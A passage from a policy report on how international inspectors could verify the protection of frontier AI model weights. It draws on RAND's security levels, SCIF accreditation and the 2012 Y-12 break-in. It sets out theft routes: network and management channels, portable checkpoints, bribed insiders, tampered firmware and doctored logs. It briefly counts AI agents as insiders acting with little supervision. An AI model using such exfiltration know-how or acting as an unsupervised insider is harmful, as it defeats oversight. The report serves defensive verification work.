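# What On-Site Inspection Can Verify About the Security of AI Model Weights

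## What model weights are and what an inspector is asked to confirm

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. The weights of the most capable models, known as frontier models, take up terabytes of storage in data centers, close to the accelerators (specialized chips such as GPUs) that train and run the models. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret because the model is worth a great deal to a competitor or could do serious harm if misused.

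Under some proposals for governing AI, countries would agree that nobody may train a frontier model without a license, and the license would require the developer to protect the finished weights from theft. An inspector from an international body could then visit the data center to confirm that its operator is doing so. No international body inspects data centers for this purpose, and existing proposals for data center inspection mostly aim to enforce limits on computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses on detecting unlicensed or oversized training runs and data centers that break agreed limits. It lists seven things for inspectors to check on site. Most concern the chips: identifiers, activity logs, total computing speed, approved models and signs of tampering. Another item is "security measures", but its six-word explanation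 leaves open what those measures should be and whether a visitor could confirm them.

### Why a copy is enough, and how one gets out

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a US research institute's study of what it would take to protect weights from thieves of different strengths. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithmic work and a great deal of computing. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of that, but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Safety training offers little protection because a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*,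 a talk on data centers and weights.

Stealing model weights, unlike stealing a drum of uranium, leaves no gap in the inventory, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays where it was. An inspector who finds the weights in place cannot tell from that whether someone else has them too, so the inspector has to examine how they are protected. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

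Size is the defender's main advantage. Nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation. That is not true of the research ideas behind a model, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats as a separate problem because a short conversation can give some of them away. But size only helps if something slows the data down. Two terabytes cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 27 minutes. If hardware holds the link to one megabyte per second, the same transfer takes about 23 days. (The experts whom RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.)

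RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Most of those relevant to an inspector in a data center involve network transfer, removal of storage media, insiders or compromised hardware.

A network transfer could use a different network from the one the operator shows to visitors. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, names three channels: the main network, the management network and covert channels. An inspector who sees an excellent firewall on the main network has therefore checked only one of them. The management network is easy to overlook. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the small processor on each server's motherboard that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. This processor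 works independently of the server's operating system and has its own network connection.

Someone can carry storage media out in a pocket or a bag, and there are often more copies of the weights than people think. During a long training run, developers regularly save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, notes that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. An attacker can bypass a well-guarded room by stealing a less secure copy kept elsewhere, and RAND lists such copies as a separate attack vector.

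Insiders already have permission to be near the weights. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placement of a job candidate among the ways to exploit insider access, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. An insider could use the same kind of access to steal weights. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, since they can act inside a company's systems with little supervision.

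Compromised hardware may be the worst case for an inspector because it looks like ordinary hardware. An attacker can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, according to the IAPS report. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers can also hide malicious code in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a component. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such code can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

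An on-site inspection would not detect distillation, a kind of copying in which an attacker sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains another model on the answers. The weights never move, and the queries arrive through the same interface that paying customers use. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

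### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks protection by the attacker it should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. For each level, the right-hand column gives one measure from RAND's benchmark that a visitor could look for.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | A log of access to sensitive assets |
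| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guards at the data center and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees | Routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A ban on devices near the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters |

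The middle column describes an outcome, and the right-hand column lists measures meant to achieve it. RAND is cautious about how well the measures do so, and calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So even if a perfect inspection found every SL5 measure present and working, experts could still disagree about whether the weights were safe from a major intelligence service.

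In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* cited security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputed the characterization and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to an outside review, and also a reason to give inspectors access. But Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026, according to Faisal, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets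 the bar of protecting against them.

Weaker attackers can also break into AI companies. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. An attacker who breaks into a company does not necessarily reach its weights. Still, if the *Financial Times* is right, neither company would qualify today for a license that required SL4, and an inspector would spend most of the visit on SL3 measures.

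### Something to check against

An inspector can observe that a door has two locks, but not that a building would defeat a foreign intelligence service. A written standard connects the two by turning the desired outcome into a list of conditions that are either met or not. Without one, inspectors can report only what they saw and whether it impressed them. The operator can dispute that impression, and a second inspector in a rival country may apply a different bar, which would make a license meant to bind both countries unworkable. RAND saw a milder version of this problem in ordinary cybersecurity, where organizations that define their own requirements can arrive at very different ideas of what robust security takes. It also warned that a fixed list can draw attention away from what a particular site needs.

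None of the common security standards is well suited to protecting model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used ones with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. The comparison included NIST's main catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53), the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an audit scheme for service companies. It found the standards effective in the settings they were written for and still useful as a foundation, but it also found gaps. They do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets. They focus on monitoring traffic in and out of the building, but in a training cluster enormous volumes of data pass between machines inside it, through links that have no inspection points. They also don't adequately cover the management network, where one intrusion can spread across the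 whole cluster, or the firmware of accelerators and network cards, which comes from so few suppliers that buyers have little leverage. Outside classified sites, they rarely require enough protection against emanations, the electromagnetic signals that equipment leaks and that an attacker can measure.

An inspector can therefore learn something about a company's general security from a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but not much about how it protects its checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that developers either treat AI data centers like traditional ones or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for assessment. It suggests an overlay that specifies how NIST's strictest set of controls must change for AI training. The IAPS report likewise found no security standard specifically for AI data centers and recommended that NIST develop one, starting from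 current best practice and working up to protection against states.

NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and is accepting comments until September 25. The draft divides an AI data center into four zones (computing, data storage, access, management), which gives an inspector at least a map of where weights are and where they could leave. It also covers risks that a general IT audit might miss, such as failure to clear accelerator memory properly, which lets the next customer on a shared machine read the previous customer's data.

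The draft is of limited use to an inspector because it analyzes threats and makes some basic recommendations, but doesn't set requirements that someone could mark as met or not met. It also covers only the computing environment. A related initiative covers the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, which are the parts that a person on foot is best placed to examine. The draft is voluntary for private companies, although *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST documents became conditions in government contracts. A separate draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), is the closest thing to a detailed checklist for the top of RAND's scale.

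### Five methods and three findings

If a standard exists and the inspector has access to the site, they can find things out in five ways: looking, counting, testing, reading records and interviewing.

In a visual inspection, someone walks along the racks that hold the weights and looks for anything that does not belong, such as an unlabelled box between a server and its network cable. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the operator carries out these sweeps routinely, but they will not reveal altered firmware.

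Counting compares what is there with what the operator has declared. The inspector might check the serial numbers of the storage drives in a rack against the inventory. A missing drive may have left the building with a copy of the weights on it, and an extra drive may hold an undeclared copy. The inventory itself may be incomplete, though, and a count in one room will not reveal a second room that the operator never mentioned.

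A performance test checks whether a control works in practice. The inspector could have a technician try to send a large dummy file out of the protected network, then see whether the system blocks it and whether anyone responds to the alarm. Operators at SL4 should already be doing something similar, since RAND's benchmark for that level includes automated and manual attempts to extract weights.

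Records cover the time when the inspector is not present. Comparing the storage room's door log with the staff rota may show that someone entered at three in the morning with no work to do there. But the operator keeps the log, and Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as a way to defeat data center inspections. At SL4, RAND calls for protecting the monitoring logs in hardware, so part of the inspector's task becomes checking the device that protects them.

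Interviews can reveal what the paperwork omits. An inspector could ask a technician, with no manager in the room, what happens to a disk when it fails. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so people often carry parts out, and a broken disk may still hold readable data. Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing key staff at AI developers to identify security concerns.

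Some of these methods produce much stronger findings than others, and it is easy to report a weak finding as a strong one. For example, an inspector may find that the room holding the weights has a door alarm, that the alarm works today, or that it has worked since the last visit.

An inspector can confirm in a minute that the alarm exists by looking at it. This is little evidence of protection, since the sensor may not be connected to anything. To check that the alarm works, the inspector opens the door and times the guards' response. This is much better evidence, but it applies only to the time of the visit, since an operator who knew the date could have repaired the alarm the evening before. For the same reason, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the alarm doesn't work on a day when the operator had every incentive to have it working, it probably didn't work last month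 either.

A license requires a finding that the alarm has worked since the last visit, which the inspector can't establish by observing or testing it on the day. Over a fast link with no speed limit, someone could steal the weights in any half hour of the year between visits. Guo and Tomlinson criticize conventional audits of AI data centers for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" and call for automatic, real-time logging instead. The inspector's evidence for the months between visits has to come from the operator's logs, repair tickets and staff recollections, and from any seals or cameras the last inspector left behind.

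## Accreditation of rooms for secret intelligence: checking walls, doors and alarms

US intelligence agencies already inspect rooms against a written standard before allowing secrets in them. Their staff may store, use or discuss Sensitive Compartmented Information, an especially sensitive category of intelligence, only inside a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which can be one room or a whole building. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires an official to accredit a SCIF before anyone uses it. The draft SL5 standard takes most of its physical rules from the SCIF system, so SCIFs are a good guide to what an inspector could check in the rooms that hold model weights.

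### From the building plan to the five-year review

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) describes the process, which begins before anyone awards a building contract. A site security manager writes a construction security plan covering who may work on the site, how guards check them and how to protect the drawings. The accrediting official, who will later approve or reject the room, must first approve this plan and the design.

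During construction, the site security manager inspects the work periodically and reports any departure from the plan within three business days. If the accrediting official asks, construction surveillance technicians also watch the workers to stop anyone from hiding a device in the structure. These technicians know both surveillance and the building trades.

The organization that wants to use the room then fills in a fixed facility checklist, a 21-page form that covers doors, locks, ducts, alarms and telephones, among other things. Most questions are yes-or-no, with space to explain a no. The accrediting official reads the form alongside the construction plan, the operating procedures and the emergency plan. The Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) also require the official or a deputy to inspect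 the room before accrediting it. The agency re-evaluates the room at least every five years after that, and sooner if the threat, the building or past performance warrants it. The facility's own security officer inspects it every year and sends the results to the accrediting official.

The five-year interval between inspections is longer than the two years for which a SCIF has to keep its visitor logs, alarm records and alarm test results. An inspector may therefore find no records from the first three years except the annual self-inspections, which the facility wrote. An international body could easily avoid this by requiring operators to keep records for at least as long as the interval between visits.

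### What a finished room hides

If a SCIF stores secrets outside safes and has no outer security, such as a fence with a controlled gate, its walls need three layers of plasterboard on studs, reinforced with plywood or steel mesh. Builders fix the mesh to the studs every six inches, then finish and paint the wall from the true floor to the true ceiling. After that, a visitor can lift a ceiling tile to check that the wall continues above the false ceiling, but can't see the reinforcement or count the welds in it.

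| Part of the room | What a visitor can check later | What someone had to see during building |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Height, finish, signs of repair | Mesh, fixings, shielding foil |
| Doors | Locks, hinges, self-closing arm, alarm contact | Reinforcing steel inside the door |
| Alarm system | Whether each sensor responds | Hidden parts of the cable route |
| Pipes and cables | Where they enter, which filters they have | What lies in filled trenches and closed walls |

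The accrediting official depends on the construction records for much of the right-hand column. The checklist has only one yes-or-no question on whether the builders followed the construction security plan.

Ducts are an exception. A duct opening of more than 96 square inches, about the area of a sheet of letter paper, generally needs steel bars or a grille to keep people out, and the specifications require builders to add a port through which an inspector can later see the bars or grille. Designers of a new data center could also make other hidden parts visible to inspectors, for instance with a removable panel over a section of shielding.

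The rules for SCIFs on foreign soil show that the agencies put little trust in walls that nobody watched being built. When a SCIF outside diplomatic premises expands into space that was not previously under tight control, builders must first strip out that space. Only Americans with security clearances may close up the walls, and someone must watch whenever workers fill in a utility trench. A checklist for examining building materials by X-ray, ultrasound, metal detector or destructive test includes paint, carpets and light bulbs.

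Existing AI data centers were built without an international observer present, and those now under construction will be too. An inspector who comes later can ask the operator for drawings and photographs, or open some walls at random. Opening walls at random is a good way to find careless work. If one wall panel in ten lacks its mesh, opening 20 panels gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that does. But it is very unlikely to find a single device hidden by a spy. If the device is behind one of a thousand panels, opening 20 gives a 2 percent chance of finding it.

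### Leaking signals and listening devices

Two specialist checks cover threats that an ordinary inspector can't see. One is TEMPEST, the US government's name for work on emanations, the signals that equipment leaks. Most of this work concerns electromagnetic signals, but a SCIF design document on WBDG, a US website of building guidance, also includes sound and vibration. Its example is a smartphone's motion sensor picking up what someone types.

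A certified specialist reviews the plans and recommends countermeasures. Much of the review is paperwork. The facility submits maps showing distances to the edge of the controlled area, marks any space within 100 meters that foreign nationals occupy, and lists every cable, power line and metal pipe that leaves the room. It has to answer fewer questions about fiber-optic cables than about copper ones. The countermeasures may include foil in the walls, filters on power lines, and non-conducting sections in metal pipes to stop them carrying signals out. The Intelligence Community considers the specialist's review necessary for accreditation, though the specialist may conclude that a room needs no shielding. In the US Navy, however, a directive of January 2023 made radio-frequency countermeasures mandatory in all new SCIFs, according to a presentation from its building command, NAVFAC (2024).

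An inspector can confirm on a visit that the filters are where the drawings show them. A technician can test the foil by placing a transmitter inside the room and measuring how much of the signal gets outside. A good result applies only to the frequencies and places tested, and it no longer holds once someone drills through the foil, for example to fit a new pipe.

Because the weights are large, this probably matters less for them than for their encryption keys, which can be as short as 32 bytes. An inspector with one day of specialist time should spend it where the operator handles keys and passwords.

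The other check is an optional search for listening devices and similar implants, which the accrediting official orders for a new or heavily renovated SCIF when it seems necessary. Finding a device proves that the room has been compromised, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is secure. A device may have been switched off during the search or may arrive in a later delivery. Microphones are a greater threat to research ideas than to weights, so in a data hall the search would have to concentrate on the racks and cables, where an implant could copy data.

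### The draft standard's Red Zones

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies these rules to AI companies. It puts every system with network access to protected models or secrets inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area built to SCIF standards. This can include offices, since the protected network may extend to a company's staff in San Francisco as well as to the data center. An inspector who visits only the data center would miss those rooms. (The network itself needs a separate inspection.)

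The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. The zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless equipment. People enter and leave through mantraps, which are small lobbies with interlocking doors at each end. Ordinary SCIFs need a lobby only where practical, mainly to block the view and muffle sound. The draft's mantraps are meant to stop one person from slipping in behind another.

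The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times, a rule called two-person integrity. Authorized people must hold "SenL-5" clearance, the top level of a private vetting scheme that stands in for government clearance. Everyone else, including vendors, must have a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do.

Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in open storage and within 15 minutes if it is in closed storage, meaning it is locked in approved containers whenever the room is empty. The reasoning is clearest in the SCIF rules for low-threat countries overseas, which require the outer wall to resist a break-in for five minutes. Guards therefore have that long to arrive when storage is open. The limit is longer for closed storage because the intruder still has to open a safe.

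A data center can't put running servers in a safe at night, so it has to count as open storage. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center also allows 15 minutes to respond to an alarm for open storage inside the United States if the site has an extra layer of security. A fence with a controlled gate, which nearly every large data center has, can qualify. The draft cites the SCIF rules without repeating this exception, and an inspector would need to know which limit applies before timing a response. Someone can pull a drive from a server in seconds, so the 15-minute limit is safe only if the outer layers would keep a thief from leaving before guards arrive.

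### Testing one entrance and one alarm

Suppose an inspector is standing at the mantrap of a Red Zone with two employees who have permission to enter.

One employee holds the outer door open while the other tries the inner one. If the inner door opens, the interlock is broken or switched off. A door that stays shut shows that the interlock works on the day of the inspection. Next, an employee badges in with the inspector close behind, and the sensor should stop them from getting through. This test is worth repeating with one of them pushing an equipment cart, which the sensor may misread as part of a person. Then one employee tries to enter with the other's badge, which a second check such as a PIN or fingerprint should prevent.

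These trials can expose a bad system but can't confirm that a system is very good. Under the SCIF specifications, an automatic entry system may admit an unauthorized person no more than once in 10,000 attempts. An inspector would need about 30,000 test attempts without a wrongful entry to be 95 percent sure that a system meets this limit. The specifications rely instead on a written certificate from the manufacturer.

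The inspector could test two-person integrity by sending one employee into an empty zone, but letting two in and having one leave would reveal more. If the system does not respond, it checks the rule only at entry, and someone could stay behind alone all night.

The entry log should now show every one of these attempts, including the refusals, at the times in the inspector's notebook. If it does, the log is recording events correctly today, though someone could still have edited last month's entries. To check further back, the inspector can pick ten people who left the company during the year and test whether their badges still work. If the badge of someone who left in March still works, the control has been failing since March. An operator who expected the visit may have cancelled old badges the evening before, but a SCIF has to keep records of people removed from the system for two years,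 and these would show ten cancellations with yesterday's date.

The alarm tests are more exact. For a door sensor, the inspector arms the system and slowly opens the door. The alarm must go off before the gap exceeds the thickness of the door, typically 1¾ inches. For a motion sensor, someone takes four steps at one step per second, stops for three to five seconds, then takes four more, and repeats this throughout the room from different directions. At least three of every four trials must set off the alarm. The repetition matters because a sensor that detects people only half the time would have a 31 percent chance of passing a single set of four trials. The prescribed pace is about 2.7 kilometers per hour, so passing is weak evidence that the sensor would detect an intruder moving much more slowly.

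Opening the cover of the alarm equipment should also trigger an alarm. The specifications require technicians to test this only at installation, unless the accrediting official asks for more testing. An outside inspector should ask for more, since an insider with simple tools may have had years to disable this alarm.

These checks show only that the sensors send a signal. To find out whether anyone acts on it, the inspector has to time the guards' arrival from the moment the alarm reaches the monitoring station. Arrival in four minutes shows only that this shift can meet the limit, and the guards may have been expecting a test. At the Y-12 nuclear site in 2012, guards failed to respond properly to real alarms. The inspector should also watch what the guards do after they arrive. At a SCIF, they may only secure the outside while they wait up to an hour for a cleared person to arrive and search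 the room. If guards at a data center did the same, an intruder could spend that hour among the servers.

Inspectors can use records to check whether the alarm has worked since the last visit. SCIFs log who armed and disarmed the system, each failure to do so, any bypassed sensors, and the results of tests every six months. The control panel stores at least six months of events unless a printer records them as they happen, and the monitoring station keeps its own records of alarms. Comparing the site's records with the station's is a better check than reading either alone, especially if a different company runs the station, because anyone covering up an incident would have to alter both.

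### Who signs the accreditation

In the SCIF system, the site security manager makes sure the room is built correctly, and the accrediting official decides whether it passes. Under the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the accrediting authority is the company's chief security officer or its site security manager. One person could therefore oversee the construction, answer the checklist and approve the answers, knowing that a refusal might delay the company's next model. An appendix to the draft raises the question of whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation."

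Government accreditation is not fully independent either, since an agency head can both accredit the agency's own SCIFs and grant them exceptions to the rules. If the head delegates these powers, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive requires that they go to different officials. The accrediting official must then request each exception in writing and explain why it is needed. A company could copy this arrangement immediately at almost no cost. It would help against carelessness, but both officials would still work for the company.

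If an outside body took over accreditation, it would have to start before the building contract is signed. The accrediting official has the most influence then, because changing a wall only requires changing a drawing. The draft concentrates on requirements that companies must plan years ahead, with the aim of making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. If the body sent its first inspector in 2029, the inspector would find the walls finished and see only their surfaces.

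The inspection body would also need a penalty it could realistically use. An accrediting official can suspend a SCIF's accreditation, after which the occupants move their secrets to another SCIF and close the room until they have fixed the problem. An AI company in the middle of a training run may have no other building to move to. Because everyone would know how disruptive a suspension would be, the body might hesitate to order one over a faulty door. Smaller penalties, such as a repair deadline with extra guards in the meantime, would be more credible.

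An accreditation is also useful internationally only if other countries accept it. US agencies must accept each other's SCIFs when these have no exceptions to the rules, even though accrediting officials have some discretion. For example, officials can approve an unusual measure that they judge to protect as well as the standard one. Rival governments would be quicker to dispute such judgments, so an international standard would have to give inspectors less discretion.

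Authorized inspectors can enter a SCIF without delay, and at short notice outside working hours, but only if they hold the right US clearance. Only teams that the US government sponsors may search for listening devices. The nearest precedent for foreign visitors is a chapter that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications* (2021) added for officers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom who work in American SCIFs. The hosts turn screens away from walkways, mark US-only areas with signs or colored tape, and restrict the visitors to approved routes. This is evidence that foreigners can work near secrets they may not read, but the chapter covers only these four close allies, whose officers hold equivalent clearances. An inspector from a rival state would learn where the sensors are and how quickly the guards respond, which would help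 someone plan a theft.

### From a room to a data hall

A whole building can be a SCIF, with entry checks at its perimeter, so size alone doesn't rule out the approach. But the rules are written for fairly quiet places, which makes them hard to apply to a busy data center.

A SCIF's staff arm the motion sensors when the last person leaves. A data hall with technicians on duty around the clock is never empty, so the sensors in its working area may never be armed. Alarms on emergency exits and tamper switches stay active, but for most of the year the hall relies on the mantrap, escorts and the two-person rule. By testing the motion sensors, the inspector would therefore learn how the hall is protected only in a situation that rarely occurs.

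Contractors put a similar strain on escorts. The SCIF specifications leave the number of escorts to the facility's security officer. If a hall had 60 outside technicians on a shift and one escort for every three, it would need 20 people with the company's highest clearance who did nothing else. An operator under pressure will give each escort more technicians, and an inspector won't see this during a visit if everyone is following the rules that day. The inspector would learn more by comparing the visitor log with the staff rota for an ordinary week.

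Cooling requires many large openings in a barrier that SCIF designers try to leave almost unbroken. The bars in a duct are six inches apart, which keeps a person out but would let an insider pass a storage drive to someone on the other side. The SCIF rules also discourage pipes and cables that cross the secure area to serve other rooms, but in data centers one cooling plant or power system often serves several halls. The draft lists isolating shared power, cooling and fire suppression among its unsolved problems.

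Deliveries are harder to control because a rack of servers won't fit through a mantrap built for people, so hardware needs a larger door. The SCIF specifications allow steel roll-up doors with deadbolts on both sides and an alarm, but a cleared person has to watch any perimeter door continuously while it is open. At a data center where parts fail every day, someone may have to stand watch for most of the working day. The inspector should spend at least as long at the loading dock as at the front entrance, and should follow one delivery in and one failed disk out. Factory-built halls are also harder to inspect, because the work that ends up hidden is done elsewhere. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to have built a module to SCIF standards may not be accurate.

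A smaller protected area would avoid much of this. The draft leaves open whether a weight enclave, the part of the network where systems can read the weights directly, needs its own rack, room or building. A single room would be enough for stored checkpoints, and the SCIF rules would apply to it almost unchanged. But accelerators must constantly read and update the weights during training, so the draft places training systems inside the enclave too, and a large training run can fill a hall. An inspector can check the hall's walls and doors much as in a SCIF, but would have to judge the daily traffic of people and parts from logs and a few hours of observation.

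## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site: checking guards and equipment

Alarms protect a site only if guards act on them. During a 2012 break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, guards mishandled alarms that had worked, although the US government had rated the site's security highly. Y-12 processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Gregory Friedman, then the Energy Department's Inspector General (its internal watchdog), called Y-12 "the Fort Knox of the Department" at a hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

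### The night of July 28

At around 4:20 in the morning on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences around the building where Y-12 keeps its highly enriched uranium. An outer fence on the ridge had no sensors, but the three fences closer to the building did, and the activists cut through all three. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) reconstructs what the guards did.

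Several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. A guard inside the building, posted beside the point of entry, checked the area with a camera that could swivel and zoom. The rules required a fixed camera for this, partly because an intruder can see which way a moving camera is pointing. The camera showed the intruders, but the guard missed them. Two of them were already through the first of the three fences and cutting the next. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking out of the gun port or window.

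A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which the Inspector General does not identify, had failed, and neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken. If it had worked, it would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

The activists hung banners, splashed blood, painted messages and hammered on the wall. Guards heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work, because workers often turned up in the dark without warning. Site officials replied there was a process for approving such work, and the Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts. The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol car answering a supervisor's phone call, and noticed the intruders only when they walked up and surrendered. Even then, the officer drew no weapon and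 let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually secured the scene.

Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that guards should arrive within one or two minutes when several sensors go off. The actual time is classified.

The break-in is good evidence that the ratings were wrong, and an inspector can learn more from those ratings than from the breach itself. It is not evidence that a thief could have taken uranium, because the intruders never got inside the building and Poneman said that many more layers of protection lay between the fences and the uranium.

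### How the site earned its high ratings

Y-12 belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile. One contractor, B&W Y-12, ran the plant and maintained the security equipment, and another, WSI-Oak Ridge, supplied the guards.

NNSA's office at the site sent headquarters quarterly reports that were positive about both the equipment and the guards. But the site office based these reports on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and headquarters based its own high ratings on the reports. A task force that NNSA's head commissioned after the break-in found that the agency relied "overwhelmingly upon Federal staff simply reviewing contractor-provided data", according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013).

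Self-assessments can be lenient even when nobody is lying. At Sandia National Laboratories, another NNSA site, managers had carried out 240 safety self-assessments since 2006, and only three found a problem serious enough to need a formal corrective plan. But outside reviewers kept finding serious and recurring problems there. In 2008, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the federal managers on site both gave the lab's physical security a passing mark. When the Energy Department's independent inspectors tested it, they gave the guards' performance the lowest possible rating.

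In May 2012, the one recent outside assessment of Y-12, by the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security, concluded that the systems there had a high probability of detecting intruders. The alarms did detect the intruders two months later, but the office had reviewed only the alarm system, not the cameras, the guards or the repairs. When NNSA cited the assessment in its defense, the Inspector General accepted the finding but pointed out how little the assessment covered. If nobody has tested the response at a data center, an inspector who reports that detection there is good should say so in the same sentence.

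Y-12's routine equipment tests were too narrow as well. Testers checked that a device was sending a "feed", but not that all its features worked. A camera that had stopped detecting movement would pass as long as it still sent a picture. A data center could likewise pass a badge reader that opens the door but no longer requires a PIN.

Investigators may also have found these problems earlier and been ignored. On the morning of the September 2012 hearing, the *Washington Post* reported on classified Energy Department reviews from 2010. According to the article, as Representative Marsha Blackburn read it at the hearing, investigators had already found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. If so, the inspection had found the problems, but the follow-up had failed. An inspector should therefore start by checking whether the operator has fixed what the last inspector found.

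### Compensatory measures and the daily list of broken equipment

When a security device breaks, the operator can use a substitute, called a compensatory measure, until the device is repaired. The usual one at Y-12 was to send a guard to check any alarm in an area where the camera didn't work.

An inspector can reasonably accept a guard in place of one camera, since a guard may notice more than a camera does. The same reasoning applies to a second camera and to a tenth, but all ten substitutions may depend on the same few guards. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, six alarms an hour will fully occupy one guard, leaving no time for a seventh. At Y-12, squirrels and other animals set off so many false alarms that the guards had become "somewhat numb" to them, as Friedman put it.

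The site was also cutting back on guards. In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard contractor ended its nightly interior patrols, reduced its roving patrols and announced that it would cut 70 jobs. NNSA officials justified the savings partly by pointing to new technology. Each decision could look sensible to the person who made it, but together they meant that Y-12 was cutting guards while relying on them to make up for broken technology.

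Federal officials at the site knew about the broken equipment. They told the Inspector General that under NNSA's system for overseeing contractors, they could do nothing as long as the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One said that a device might never be repaired because of the cost, which would make the measure permanent. NNSA's Pantex plant in Texas, by contrast, required federal approval for each measure. An inspector at a data center should ask when each measure began, who carries it out and how many other measures depend on the same person.

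Contractor and federal officials received a daily report of all degraded equipment at Y-12, but nobody worked out whether the faults together left a whole area exposed. Sorting the report by location would have shown which faults were clustered around the uranium building, and sorting it by age would have shown that a camera there had been broken for about 180 days. Comparing it with the guards' roster would have shown who was supposed to cover for the broken devices, and whether the patrol cuts had removed those guards. An inspector could do all of this in an afternoon without special expertise.

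The list of broken equipment might have left out a faulty device that passed its test because it still sent a picture. It also would not have included equipment that the site had never installed. For example, before the uranium building was completed in 2008, NNSA had cut a planned barrier that was meant to delay intruders. Some officials defended that decision by citing the building's other security features, while others attributed it to the budget.

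The guards didn't see the list. They told the Inspector General that they often learned a camera was broken only when they tried to use it during an alarm. An inspector can easily check for this problem by asking a guard who has just come on duty which cameras are out, then comparing the answer with that day's list. Data centers may be especially prone to it because, as at Y-12, the guards may work for a security firm and the technicians for a different employer.

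### Why repairs took so long

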